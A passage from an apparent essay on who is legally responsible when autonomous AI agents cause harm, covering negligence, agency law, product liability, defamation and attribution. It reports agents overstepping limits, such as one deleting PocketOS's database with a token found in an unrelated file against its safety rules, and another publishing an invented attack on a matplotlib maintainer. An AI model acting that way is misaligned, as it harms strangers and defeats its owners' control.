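An owner who did not foresee a particular incident may still be negligent, because negligence normally concerns whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not its details. Nobody could have predicted an attack on one particular maintainer. But an owner who tells an agent to deal with strangers by itself and to blog about its work can predict that it will sometimes write about those strangers, and that some of what it writes will be false or cruel.

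What an owner ought to foresee also changes as evidence accumulates. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) proposes adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971 to agents, treating the user as the animal's keeper. Under the Act, a keeper can be liable without proof of fault if, for example, they knew that their dog had attacked people before. In February 2026 owners had few reports of agents attacking strangers, but by December they could read about hundreds of incidents, many of which began with a harmless task.

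The owner in the matplotlib case could have set up an approval step beforehand and taken the post down afterwards, even though they may well have been unable to prevent the attack at the moment the agent published it. Similarly, a driver who has fallen asleep can't brake, but could have stopped on first feeling tired.

Owners can make it more plausible that they could not have foreseen or prevented harm by not monitoring their agents. If ignorance excused them, an owner who never opened the logs would have a better defence than one who read them regularly and missed something. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that the balance of blame might shift if someone could show that the agents in an incident ran under negligent policies, and it notes that some early AI stunts involved "wilful negligence". *Operational Agency* (2026) cites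 Jennifer Arlen's work on corporate crime, which ties a firm's liability to how much it invests in monitoring and policing itself. Applied to agents, this would mean treating a failure to monitor as a fault in itself.

Nobody can read everything that an always-on agent produces, and an agent that needed that much attention would be of little use. But the owner can choose which acts to review. It is worth requiring approval for a post that names a real person, but not for a typo correction. The owner can also publish an address for complaints so that strangers can report problems the owner missed.

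An owner who had done all this could still be unlucky. The agent might bypass the approval step in a way nobody had reported before, or the model provider might change the model without announcing it. In such cases, not knowing is quite a good excuse, and the owner is not to blame for that post.

Even an owner who did not know what an agent was doing chose to run it. Someone who keeps a large dog near a playground may take every sensible precaution and still accept that they must pay if it bites a child. Most owners run agents for their own convenience or profit, and the people harmed never agreed to share the risk. This is a reason to make owners explain what happened and pay for the harm, even when they cannot fairly be blamed for it.

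### When nobody is to blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a *responsibility gap*. We hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour because they can predict and influence it. A machine that learns while in use comes to follow rules that neither its manufacturer nor its operator wrote or can predict. They therefore lack the control that would make it fair to hold them responsible, and we cannot hold the machine responsible instead.

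The argument applies to agents even though a language model's weights usually stay fixed while an agent runs. An OpenClaw agent can still change how it behaves, because it writes its own memory and can edit its own instructions. After a month it may behave in ways that its owner did not set up and its model provider never tested.

Still, people can know in advance that a machine is unpredictable. An owner who can't tell what an agent will do next can decide not to give it a blog, and a manufacturer can decide not to sell it for some uses. The gap in blame is therefore real but smaller than Matthias suggests. It covers harm that happens even though everyone took reasonable care, including when deciding whether to use the agent at all.

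Victims can still receive an explanation and compensation when no one is to blame. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an agent cannot owe a duty, so the law has to assign the duty to someone else, such as whoever deployed the agent. *No One to Blame* argues that where no one can meet the conditions for accountability, governments can assign liability regardless of fault or restrict the use of such systems. The victim may still feel that something is missing, because compensation is not an admission of wrongdoing, and in some cases no one will have done wrong.

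Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent has no owner or its owner cannot be identified. An owner can die while the agent's server is still running, or can hide behind a series of shell companies. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) compares such agents to feral animals. Owners are liable for the harm their animals do, but no particular person is liable for harm done by feral animals, so the law punishes people who abandon animals. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) borrows the *peculium* from Roman law, a fund that limited how much an owner had to pay. Under this model, an agent would need registered capital or insurance before it could operate, and victims could claim against that.

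Such a fund might encourage companies to use their agents to avoid liability. Waltermann, of Maastricht University, considers it a misconception that this danger rules out holding AI systems legally responsible. The danger depends largely on whether victims can also claim against a negligent owner. If they can, the fund adds to their protection. But if the fund caps their compensation, an owner could put a small sum into a dangerous agent's fund and treat that as the price of running it.

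### When the nearest person gets the blame

Blame can also fall on someone who deserves little of it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve opened as designed and then jammed, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in one crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline. The plant's managers had known for weeks about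 trouble with the pipe where the accident began and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that attention stayed on them and shifted away from the people who had designed the control room and skimped on maintenance. She sees the same danger for the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018.

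The office manager at the travel company is in a similar position. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) calls such a worker an "explainer-of-record", someone who must justify an AI system's decision to the people it affects. The paper draws on interviews with 16 workers in health care, finance and management, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). For example, an employee might have to tell a customer why a system refused a loan, although the employee could neither see the reasons nor change the result. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, and the systems were workplace decision tools, not agents acting on the web. But the interviews do show that a company can, without anyone planning it, make employees explain decisions they have no power to make.

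The matplotlib agent's owner chose its settings, told it not to ask, and kept the power to stop it, so the owner was mostly not in a crumple zone. Someone who pays $20 a month for a ready-made agent has much less control. The maker decides what the agent remembers and when it asks for permission, and the buyer may never see the relevant setting. If that agent libels a shop employee, blaming only the buyer would protect the maker, which could have prevented a thousand similar posts by changing a default.

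In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of AI experts whether they agreed with a related statement, "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles reports that 55% agreed and 17% strongly agreed, while another 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed and 10% were neutral. The organisers had chosen the panel, and only 29 people answered, so the 72% majority was about 21 people.

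The majority's main worry was that talk of autonomous agents helps companies avoid responsibility. Chesterman, who was on the panel, summarised this as "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Among the dissenters, Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University thought that treating agents as autonomous need not make governance fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would avoid treating them this way for high-stakes decisions but saw no harm in it elsewhere. Part of this disagreement may be verbal, since an agent can be autonomous in the sense of choosing its own steps without being accountable for them.

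The organisers recommended naming a human accountable for every decision, and also governing the whole system, including its developers and the company that deploys it. SmarterArticles points out that these recommendations conflict, because a company can name someone much more easily than it can reform a system. The conflict shrinks if the named person's job is to explain the agent's actions and stop it, and if others can still be blamed and made to pay. The person then needs access to the logs and the power to switch the agent off, because an office manager with neither could only take complaints.

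### One deletion, four rules

When several parties contributed to a harm, one could divide responsibility according to who had control, who benefited, who knew about the danger, or who could have prevented the harm most cheaply. The deletion of PocketOS's database is a useful test case because all the parties are known. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, recounts that the agent ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It found the access token it needed in an unrelated file.

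Suppose a traveller arrived at a rental desk during the outage, found no record of their booking and missed a wedding. The traveller had no contract with any of the four companies in the table.

| Rule | PocketOS (owner) | Cursor (maker of the agent software) | Anthropic (model provider) | Railway (platform) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Chose the task and the machine | Set defaults for when the agent asks | Trained the model | Decided what a delete command does |
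| Benefit | Cheaper programming | Income from the tool | Income from the model | Hosting fees, with or without an agent |
| Knowledge | Could have known a token was within reach | Could see how its tool behaves for many users | Could test how the model behaves in general | Knew that deletions took effect at once |
| Cheap prevention | Keep a recent backup elsewhere | Require approval for deletions | Train the model further, with uncertain results | Delay deletions |

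*Control* is the best-established basis for holding an owner responsible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that an employer answers for an employee's wrongs because the employer controls how the employee works, not only the result. This reasoning fits agents imperfectly. PocketOS set the goal, but the model and Cursor's program largely determined how the agent pursued it. A strict test of control over how the work is done would therefore shift some responsibility from the owner to the companies that built the agent.

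Dividing responsibility by *benefit* is appealing because those who profit from agents can spread the cost of accidents across their customers. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, made a similar point on the expert panel when he said that "someone profits from the decisions they make". But the rule gives little guidance about a hobbyist who earns nothing from an agent that ruins somebody's reputation. Dividing responsibility by *knowledge* has the same weakness as the "on its own" excuse, because it favours whoever avoids finding out, unless the rule also counts what a party should have known.

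The *cheap prevention* rule gives the clearest answer here. The delay that Railway has since added to deletions protects every customer from unwanted deletions by any agent or tired human. PocketOS could also have protected itself fairly cheaply with a separate backup, so the rule would probably divide the cost between the two companies. The rule invites hindsight, since after any accident someone can think of a cheap precaution. It can also make a party pay even if it did nothing wrong by the standards of the time.

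The same rule leads to a different result for libel. A platform cannot easily check whether each of millions of posts is true, but an owner can require approval before an agent writes about a named person. If the agent comes with that approval switched off, its maker could change the default for everyone at once. Because the result depends on the facts, the rule is harder to apply than one that always holds the same party responsible, but it is better suited to agents.

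The owner should usually be the first to explain what happened, regardless of who ends up paying, because the owner has the instructions and the session history. PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, explained publicly while he was still trying to restore service.

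## What the law says about who pays

Compensation for what an agent did has to come from a person or company that a court can order to pay, and an owner's explanation of what happened is no substitute. Suing the agent itself would achieve nothing. *Agentic AI Part II*, a guide by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, explains that an agent cannot appear in court or pay damages. An agent also owns nothing that a successful claimant could seize.

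Some scholars would give agents legal duties of their own. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Cullen O'Keefe and several co-authors argue that developers should build agents for high-stakes work to refuse to break the law, even when their owners want them to. Their proposal does not require treating agents as legal persons. It might prevent some harm, but someone other than the agent would have to pay for any harm that still occurred.

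The word "agent" suggests that an old body of law already covers the problem. In the common law, the judge-made law of England, the United States and many other countries, an agent is someone, such as an estate agent, who agrees to act for another person, the *principal*, under that person's control. The agent owes the principal loyalty and can bind the principal to a contract, and the principal must often pay for the agent's wrongs.

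Deborah DeMott of Duke University led the drafting of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard American summary of agency law. In a passage quoted by Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, she writes that an AI agent "lacks capacity to be an 'agent' in a common law agency relationship". The *Restatement* defines agency as a relation between two persons who both consent to it, and software is not a person and cannot consent. The *Restatement*'s commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

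This changes what a claimant has to prove, though owners can still be liable. If an agent is a tool, its actions are at most the owner's own, and the claimant must usually show that the owner was at fault. If it is more like an employee, the owner pays for its wrongs even after choosing and supervising it carefully. The choice of comparison can therefore decide a case in which the owner didn't know what the agent was doing.

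DeMott's view has opponents. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* argues that agency law can govern AI agents if it adapts over time, as the common law usually does. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, uses agency law and the economics of delegation to describe what can go wrong when someone hands a task to an agent, an approach that works whether or not the software is legally an agent. Desai and Riedl (2026) think the technical links between AI agents and their developers already constrain the agents, arguably more than the law constrains human agents. They therefore consider better software a better remedy than rules modelled on people. Their argument seems truer of a subscription product than of an OpenClaw agent on a private machine, because the agent's owner can change models at will and no company can switch it off.

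### Claims that remain open

*Negligence* is the most general claim. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable person would have, and thereby caused the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* describes the existing rule in the state's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care in managing their property. The rule's wording does not distinguish software from other property.

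AB 316 added a section on artificial intelligence to California's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026. The section, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but may still use any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

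AB 316 has a narrow effect. An owner can no longer argue that the agent caused the harm and the owner didn't, but can still argue that no reasonable person would have foreseen what the agent did. A good lawyer will try to present the first argument as the second. The claimant still has to prove everything else. The law creates no new claim and doesn't help anyone find an owner. California's labour federation supported the bill, while the technology association TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it.

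Negligence also fits some harms better than others. Courts readily compensate people for physical injury and damaged property, but they are much more reluctant to do so for purely financial loss, and they usually treat harm to reputation as a matter for defamation law. A stranger whose server was wrecked by an agent would have a fairly ordinary negligence claim, while the tour guide whom a travel company's agent called a thief would probably have to sue for defamation instead.

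*Vicarious liability* would be more useful to the guide, because it makes an employer pay for an employee's wrongs in the course of the job. It could be applied to an AI agent by analogy, but an employer takes over a liability that the employee has already incurred, and software incurs none. *The Phantom Agent* (2026), a paper from Stanford's law school, suggests that courts could get around this by treating an agent's conduct as intentional for specific legal purposes, without deciding whether it has a mind or making it a legal person. Even then, an owner could argue that the agent was more like an independent contractor, whose client sets the goal and usually doesn't pay for the contractor's mistakes.

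Courts have sometimes reached the same result without the analogy. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, the airline argued that the chatbot was legally separate from the company and responsible for itself. A Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. Better Markets takes the case as a sign that courts will hold companies responsible for agents too. The ruling is encouraging, but it concerned the airline's negligent misstatement to a customer who had relied on its website. The tribunal did not have to consider what the airline owed to people it had never dealt with.

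Contract law has dealt with automated transactions for longer. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every American state except New York has adopted, allows two parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract even if no human read the terms. The television buyer from the first section could therefore find that their agent had bought an extended warranty. It is less clear how far the buyer must honour a purchase that falls outside the agent's instructions. Frankfurt Kurnit says that will probably depend on how much authority the buyer delegated and what the agent's set-up led the seller to believe. The shop employee whom the agent accused of fraud has no contract with the buyer to rely on.

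### Product liability, and the harms Europe left out

*Product liability* lets someone injured by a defective product claim from its manufacturer. American law recognises defects in manufacture, design and warnings, but courts disagree about when software counts as a product. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) would treat poor training data as a manufacturing defect, like a bad batch of steel. He thinks AI mostly fits the existing law, which needs only targeted changes.

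The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, names software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Manufacturers must pay for harm caused by a defect even if they were careful. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider the product's ability to keep learning after the sale. A manufacturer that still controls a product through updates cannot avoid liability by showing that an update introduced the defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claimant shows that this is likely.

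These rules are useful for someone harmed by software they cannot inspect. But Article 6 covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Property and data used only for work are excluded, as is damage to reputation. Under the preamble, purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not by themselves grounds for a claim.

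Few of the victims described so far could claim under the directive. A family whose photographs an agent erased could, but PocketOS could not claim for its business database, nor could a traveller who missed a wedding because of the outage. The tour guide could claim only if the accusation caused him a medically recognised illness, and he would also have to show that the product was defective. The directive also exempts free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. This exemption probably covers OpenClaw itself, but a company that sold a product containing OpenClaw would be liable as the manufacturer.

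The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in claims under national law, including claims for harms that the product rules don't cover, but the European Commission withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks to Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about what the withdrawal left unresolved, and reports renewed calls for legislation. Until something replaces the directive, a European whose reputation is ruined depends on the defamation law of whichever country's courts will hear the case.

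### Defamation without a human author

Defamation is the claim that best fits an agent's false accusation. In American law, the claimant must show that the defendant communicated a false statement of fact about them to someone else, that the statement damaged their reputation, and that the defendant was at fault. To establish fault, a private individual normally needs to show only negligence. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. The Supreme Court later extended this requirement to other public figures.

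An inattentive owner benefits from that second standard. Someone who never reads an agent's posts cannot know that one of them is false, and the Supreme Court held in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) that failing to investigate is not enough to meet the standard. A careless owner may therefore be less likely to lose a defamation suit brought by a senator than one brought by a shop employee.

Two recent cases show that courts can disagree about whether a company is liable for its AI's output. In May 2025 a Georgia court dismissed a lawsuit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely described as accused of embezzlement. The judge relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that its output could be wrong, and partly on the only journalist to read the false statement not having believed it. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier,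 2026) reports that the court rejected the arguments that users can check the summaries for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly.

Schneier connects the German case to an old distinction between carriers and publishers. A telephone company is not liable for what its customers say, but a newspaper is liable for what it prints because it chooses the words. The court treated Google as the publisher of its summaries. The ruling may not extend far to agents that run on someone else's machine. Google displayed the summaries on its own page, whereas the company whose model drafted the attack on the matplotlib maintainer returned the text to a customer, whose software then posted it on a blog.

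### The owner's permission and the platform's

An agent that shops on Amazon with its owner's password has the owner's permission to use the account, but Amazon may object. The question of whose permission counts has reached a federal appeals court in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, which makes a web browser with a built-in shopping agent.

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. It had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), which involved a company that collected people's Facebook data with their consent. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, ruled that the users' consent was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stop. The judges compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and turns up at the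 bank with a shotgun, whom the bank can turn away despite the friend's permission.

In March 2026 a district court in California found that Perplexity's agent had probably broken the law in a similar way, even where a user had let it into their account, and issued an order keeping the agent out (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law*, 2026).

The Ninth Circuit cancelled the order on 4 August. It decided that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, because the users had done so through their own computers. It did not decide that an owner's permission outweighs a platform's. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges as writing that the agent "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges were also concerned that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people who use agents into criminals.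 On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court turned down Amazon's latest request on 10 September and left the ruling in place. The case continues in the lower court.

The ruling on Perplexity's shopping agent concerns a temporary order, one federal statute and its Californian counterpart, and the judges said they were not setting up a new legal regime for agents. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) therefore goes too far in concluding that no statute now lets retailers and publishers bar traffic from AI agents. A court might well decide differently about an agent that runs on its maker's servers. The judges also noted that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. If those terms forbid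 agents, Amazon can close the account of a customer who sends one, and could perhaps sue for breach of contract.

This moves the risk from the agent's maker to its owner. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting beneath McCarthy's article, asks how the ruling affects Perplexity's users, since Amazon might bring the same hacking claims against them. He also expects courts to look more closely at what the maker does to help, and to hold it responsible if it does too much, although nobody yet knows how much that is.

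The case helps strangers less than it helps platforms. It supports the idea that an owner acts through an agent, which would help anyone trying to sue an owner. But the judges expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for its agent's actions in other claims, such as negligence. Permission for an agent to use a website is also no defence for what it writes there.

### Model providers and chains of agents

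Whether these claims are adequate matters more in the United States than it might elsewhere, because the White House would rather keep AI safe through lawsuits than through new rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt whether American law covers agents that go rogue, and that members of Congress are drafting bills.

Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability, especially for the developers of models. Such a gap could arise because the provider of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know of the person its customer's agent harms, and can point to the owner's instructions, the agent software and whatever the agent wrote into its own memory. The claimant has to show that the model was defective despite these other influences. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*,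 argues that agency law lacks the tools to deal with developers who keep influencing an agent while it works for somebody else. She calls them "shadow principals" and would adapt existing duties, such as loyalty, to cover them. Her proposal works better for a shopping agent that quietly favours stores paying its maker a commission than for a model whose provider gains nothing from the harmful act.

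There is still a decent argument for putting more of the cost on developers. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, observes that AI systems are so opaque and complex that hardly anyone else can find or fix their defects. It also says that a user, such as a doctor who knows a tool's error rate and relies on it anyway, should share the blame, and that liability can teach such users to be careful. By that reasoning, a model provider should be liable for a fault that affects all its customers' agents, and an owner should be liable for turning off the approval step.

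Liability is harder to divide when agents pass work to other agents. If the travel company's agent gets another firm's agent to write to hotels, and that agent uses a third firm's agent to collect the addresses, no human chose that combination. Anita Srinivasan, in a blog post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that this makes several doctrines hard to apply. Product liability has rules for the maker of a component and for the company that assembles it into a product, but those rules depend on someone having picked the parts in advance. Vicarious liability requires a principal who authorised the act. Courts can hold several wrongdoers liable for one harm, but they need to know what each contributed, and agents rarely keep records of what they passed to one another.

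Srinivasan also objects that AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the defence of autonomy. The text seems clear on this, since it covers every defendant who developed, modified or used the AI, but it does not set how much each of them pays. Srinivasan suggests several answers, including a presumption that the developer of the first agent in the chain is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. A claimant could then start by suing one company and leave it to pursue the others. Srinivasan also wants governments to require a record at every handover and a verifiable identity for each agent.

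Better Markets presents supply chains as less of a problem. When several companies in a chain are jointly liable for a faulty product, the injured person can recover damages from any of them, so each company has a reason to watch the others. This is a fair reply for a traveller who was physically hurt, but it helps the tour guide less, because there may be no company in the chain that is liable to the guide.

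### The FTC chairman's objection to "rogue" agents

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. In Austin on 25 September 2026, he said he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". According to Brinsa, he added that when AI companies had blamed a system for escaping their control, its logs later showed it had been following instructions.

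This description of agents is too sweeping. Many of the agents in an experiment described earlier posted messages that their instructions forbade. Brinsa cites PocketOS as another exception, because the agent there broke its written safety rules, although it stayed within the access it had been given. But Ferguson's legal point still holds. Someone supplied the access, and a company's liability need not depend on whether its agent obeyed instructions.

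He also does not want developers to pay for everything. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake customer reviews. In Brinsa's summary, he believes the provider of a tool with lawful uses is liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use it to break the law. Few model providers would know this about an owner who asked for bug fixes.

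The chairman's remarks are not law, but companies would be unwise to ignore them. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reads the FTC's position as extending a company's consumer-protection liability to what its agents do. In October the FTC was planning to seek information and testimony from leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*. The FTC's scrutiny may restrain companies that sell or deploy agents, but it will do little for someone libelled by a hobbyist, because the agency polices business practices and does not bring libel cases for individuals.

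### Should owners pay even when they were careful?

Under *strict liability*, the claimant must prove that the defendant's activity caused the harm, but not that the defendant was careless. Better Markets predicts that courts will eventually apply a standard close to this to companies that use agents, especially after a major accident.

The classic economic case for strict liability comes from Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Negligence law gives people a reason to be careful, but once they are careful enough, it gives them no reason to do less of a risky activity. For example, a thousand owners might each have an agent that is worth $50 a year to them but, despite reasonable precautions, does an average of $80 of harm a year to strangers. Under negligence, the owners owe nothing and keep their agents running, at a combined net loss to owners and strangers of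 $30,000 a year. Under strict liability, each owner would have to pay $80 a year for a $50 benefit, and so would switch the agent off. If each agent were worth $200 a year, the owners would keep them running and compensate the strangers.

Strict liability also means the victim doesn't have to prove what happened inside a system that only the owner can inspect. And strangers can do little to protect themselves. Unlike a pedestrian, who can look before crossing, the tour guide had no way to prevent an email he never saw.

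Herbosch answers that the difficulties are less new than they look. Patients who sue a hospital also struggle to show which decision caused an injury, and courts have developed ways of handling that. He thinks AI raises distinctive problems only where systems are complex or benefit third parties. An agent that repairs free software falls into the second category, because it benefits thousands of people who pay its owner nothing. Strict liability could put an end to agents that do more good than harm if their owners had to pay for all the harm and received none of the benefit.

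*The AI Criminal Mastermind* would adapt the law on animals to agents. Under that law, a dog's keeper pays without proof of fault only after learning that the dog is dangerous. This offers a compromise for agents, because owners would have a strong reason to act after a first complaint, while an owner whose agent had never attacked anyone would be judged by ordinary negligence. But an agent's character can change overnight when its provider updates the model or it edits its own instructions. That makes it hard to decide whether it is still the same agent, and makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a dog. The rules on animals also exist mainly for harms such as bites and trampled crops rather than harm done by lying.

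The US Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability for defamation without some fault, and later cases have narrowed that rule, at most, to matters of public concern. A legislature could therefore make owners strictly liable much more easily when an agent deletes a database than when it defames a software maintainer. Changing who must prove fault might face similar objections. Requiring owners to keep their logs is probably a more promising reform for defamation cases, because it would help claimants harmed by an owner's carelessness prove it.

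Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in 2026. According to The Regulatory Review, the bill would require consumer-facing agents to keep records of their actions and to work under an authorisation that is documented, limited in scope and revocable. It would also direct NIST, the federal standards institute, to identify technical standards for how agents prove their identity to platforms. Going by that summary, the bill would give claimants better evidence if it passed, but it would not decide which party pays.

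Whatever the liability rule, a claimant can collect only what the defendant can pay, and many owners would need insurance to pay a judgment. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add to their policies. One of them removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", the part of a business policy that normally covers libel. A business therefore has to read its own policy to know whether it is covered. Hobbyists are often less protected, since standard American home insurance covers injuries and damaged property but usually includes libel only as an optional extra.

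### The matplotlib attack as a lawsuit

If Scott Shambaugh, the maintainer whom the agent attacked in February, sued in California under California law, his best claim would be defamation. The first defendant would be the agent's owner.

He would start by finding false statements of fact in the post. American courts generally treat insults and speculation about motives as opinion, so claims over "little fiefdom" and the charge of hypocrisy would probably fail. He would have a better chance with the details the agent invented and presented as fact, provided they damaged his reputation.

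Then he would have to show that the owner published them. AB 316 removes the owner's best-known excuse, that the agent wrote and posted the text by itself. Publication can also happen through negligence, and an owner who connects an agent to a blog and tells it not to ask could be accused of that. He could also argue that the owner is liable for leaving the post up. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, people are liable if they know that a defamatory statement is on display on property they control and unreasonably leave it there. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a California court let a jury decide whether a tavern's owner was responsible for a libel on the wall of the men's toilet, after the bartender heard about it and did not remove it. The agent told its owner about the bad reactions at matplotlib, and the post stayed up. If the owner also knew what the post said, the same rule might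 apply to the blog.

Whether the owner was at fault depends partly on whether Shambaugh counts as a public figure. The owner's lawyer would argue that he does, because he helps run a very widely used library and wrote publicly about the attack. But the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants cannot turn someone into a public figure by attacking them, and closing a pull request is not an attempt to gain public attention. If Shambaugh is a private individual, he has to show that the owner was negligent. The instruction "you respond, dont ask me" would be strong evidence of that, and the court could order the owner to hand over the logs, which might contain worse instructions. If he is a public figure, he has to prove that the owner knew the claims were false or seriously doubted them. An owner who really had not read the post before publication would then have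 a good chance of winning, at least for the first few days the post was online.

Without proof of actual malice, he would also have to show real injury. Courts accept humiliation and distress as injury, but most of the comments he saw did not take the agent's side, and there is no report that he lost work, so the award might be small. California also lets defendants ask for early dismissal of claims arising from speech on public issues, and a claimant who loses at that stage usually pays the defendant's legal fees.

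The other possible defendants are easier to identify but harder to sue successfully. GitHub could rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what someone else posts. GitHub's terms make the person who sets up an automated account responsible for its actions, but Shambaugh probably could not enforce that promise because it is made to GitHub. Section 230 would help the owner less, because it protects people from liability for information provided by *another* person or company, and the agent is a tool, not a person or company. The owner might argue that the model provider supplied the words, but Shambaugh could answer that the owner's instructions helped produce them.

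The developers of OpenClaw gave away a general-purpose program. To hold them liable, Shambaugh would have to identify a defect in it, such as a default that lets an agent publish without approval, and then persuade a court that product liability covers harm to reputation. A claim against a model provider would fail without the owner's records, because the owner used several providers and nobody can otherwise tell which company's model wrote the post.

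The case therefore depends on identifying the one anonymous defendant. American courts allow a claim against "John Doe", and the claimant can then ask the court to order companies such as GitHub and X to disclose what they know about an account. The Constitution protects anonymous speech, so courts following *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001) and similar decisions first require evidence that the claim is sound and try to give the anonymous person a chance to object. Shambaugh could probably meet that test for the invented details. The companies might then disclose a name, or they might have only a throwaway email address and the IP address of a privacy service.

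He would also have to file by February 2027, because California allows one year for a defamation claim. He could preserve the claim by suing an unknown defendant before that deadline, but he would normally have to deliver the court papers to a real person within three years of filing. If he still had not identified anyone by then, the court would dismiss the case, and he would have to pay for the search himself.

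## Identity and delegation: tracing an act to a person

*Attribution* means tracing an act to a particular agent, and then tracing that agent to a person or organisation. Scott Shambaugh could name the GitHub account that attacked him, but he could not trace it to a person. Railway, which hosted PocketOS's database, was missing the first link. It could see whose access token came with the deletion command, but not that an agent had sent it.

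### Where the trail breaks

An act can't be traced to an agent when the agent's activity looks like somebody else's, as when one of OpenAI's Dots signs in to a shop with its owner's password. Inside companies, agents that employees build in customer databases and project trackers often run on the employees' own credentials, according to *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026). An employer who finds an employee's name in the log may then blame that person for something the agent did.

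Shared accounts are worse, because if five agents use one account, the log shows neither which agent acted nor who started it. Stojan (2026), in *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*, cites a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, which reports that 43% of organisations rely on shared accounts for agents, 31% let agents operate under a human's identity, and 68% cannot reliably tell agents' activity from people's in their logs. These figures are rough because the note pools vendor-sponsored surveys that used different methods.

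The link from agent to owner breaks when nobody has checked who opened the account. It can also lead to the wrong person, as it would have once an impostor had administrative access to Ash, the laboratory agent. A register of owners would have listed Ash's owner, who had not given the orders. That can be worse than having no link, because an investigator who already has a name may stop looking.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Autonomous Agents, Human Consequences* (2025) reports on a workshop whose participants warned of a "traceability crisis". Several wanted "responsibility anchors", which are identity markers and records that stay with an agent as it moves between systems. Most of the technology for this already exists, because websites have long had to let one program act for a person on another company's service.

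### How an agent can prove who it is

*Authentication* means checking that someone is who they claim to be. *Authorisation* means deciding what they may do. A *credential* is whatever they present as proof, such as a passport, a password or a signed file. A hotel receptionist authenticates a guest by looking at a passport, then hands over a key card that authorises the guest to open one room. The card has no name on it, so it works for anyone who finds it. Many access tokens work the same way, including the one the agent found before it deleted PocketOS's database.

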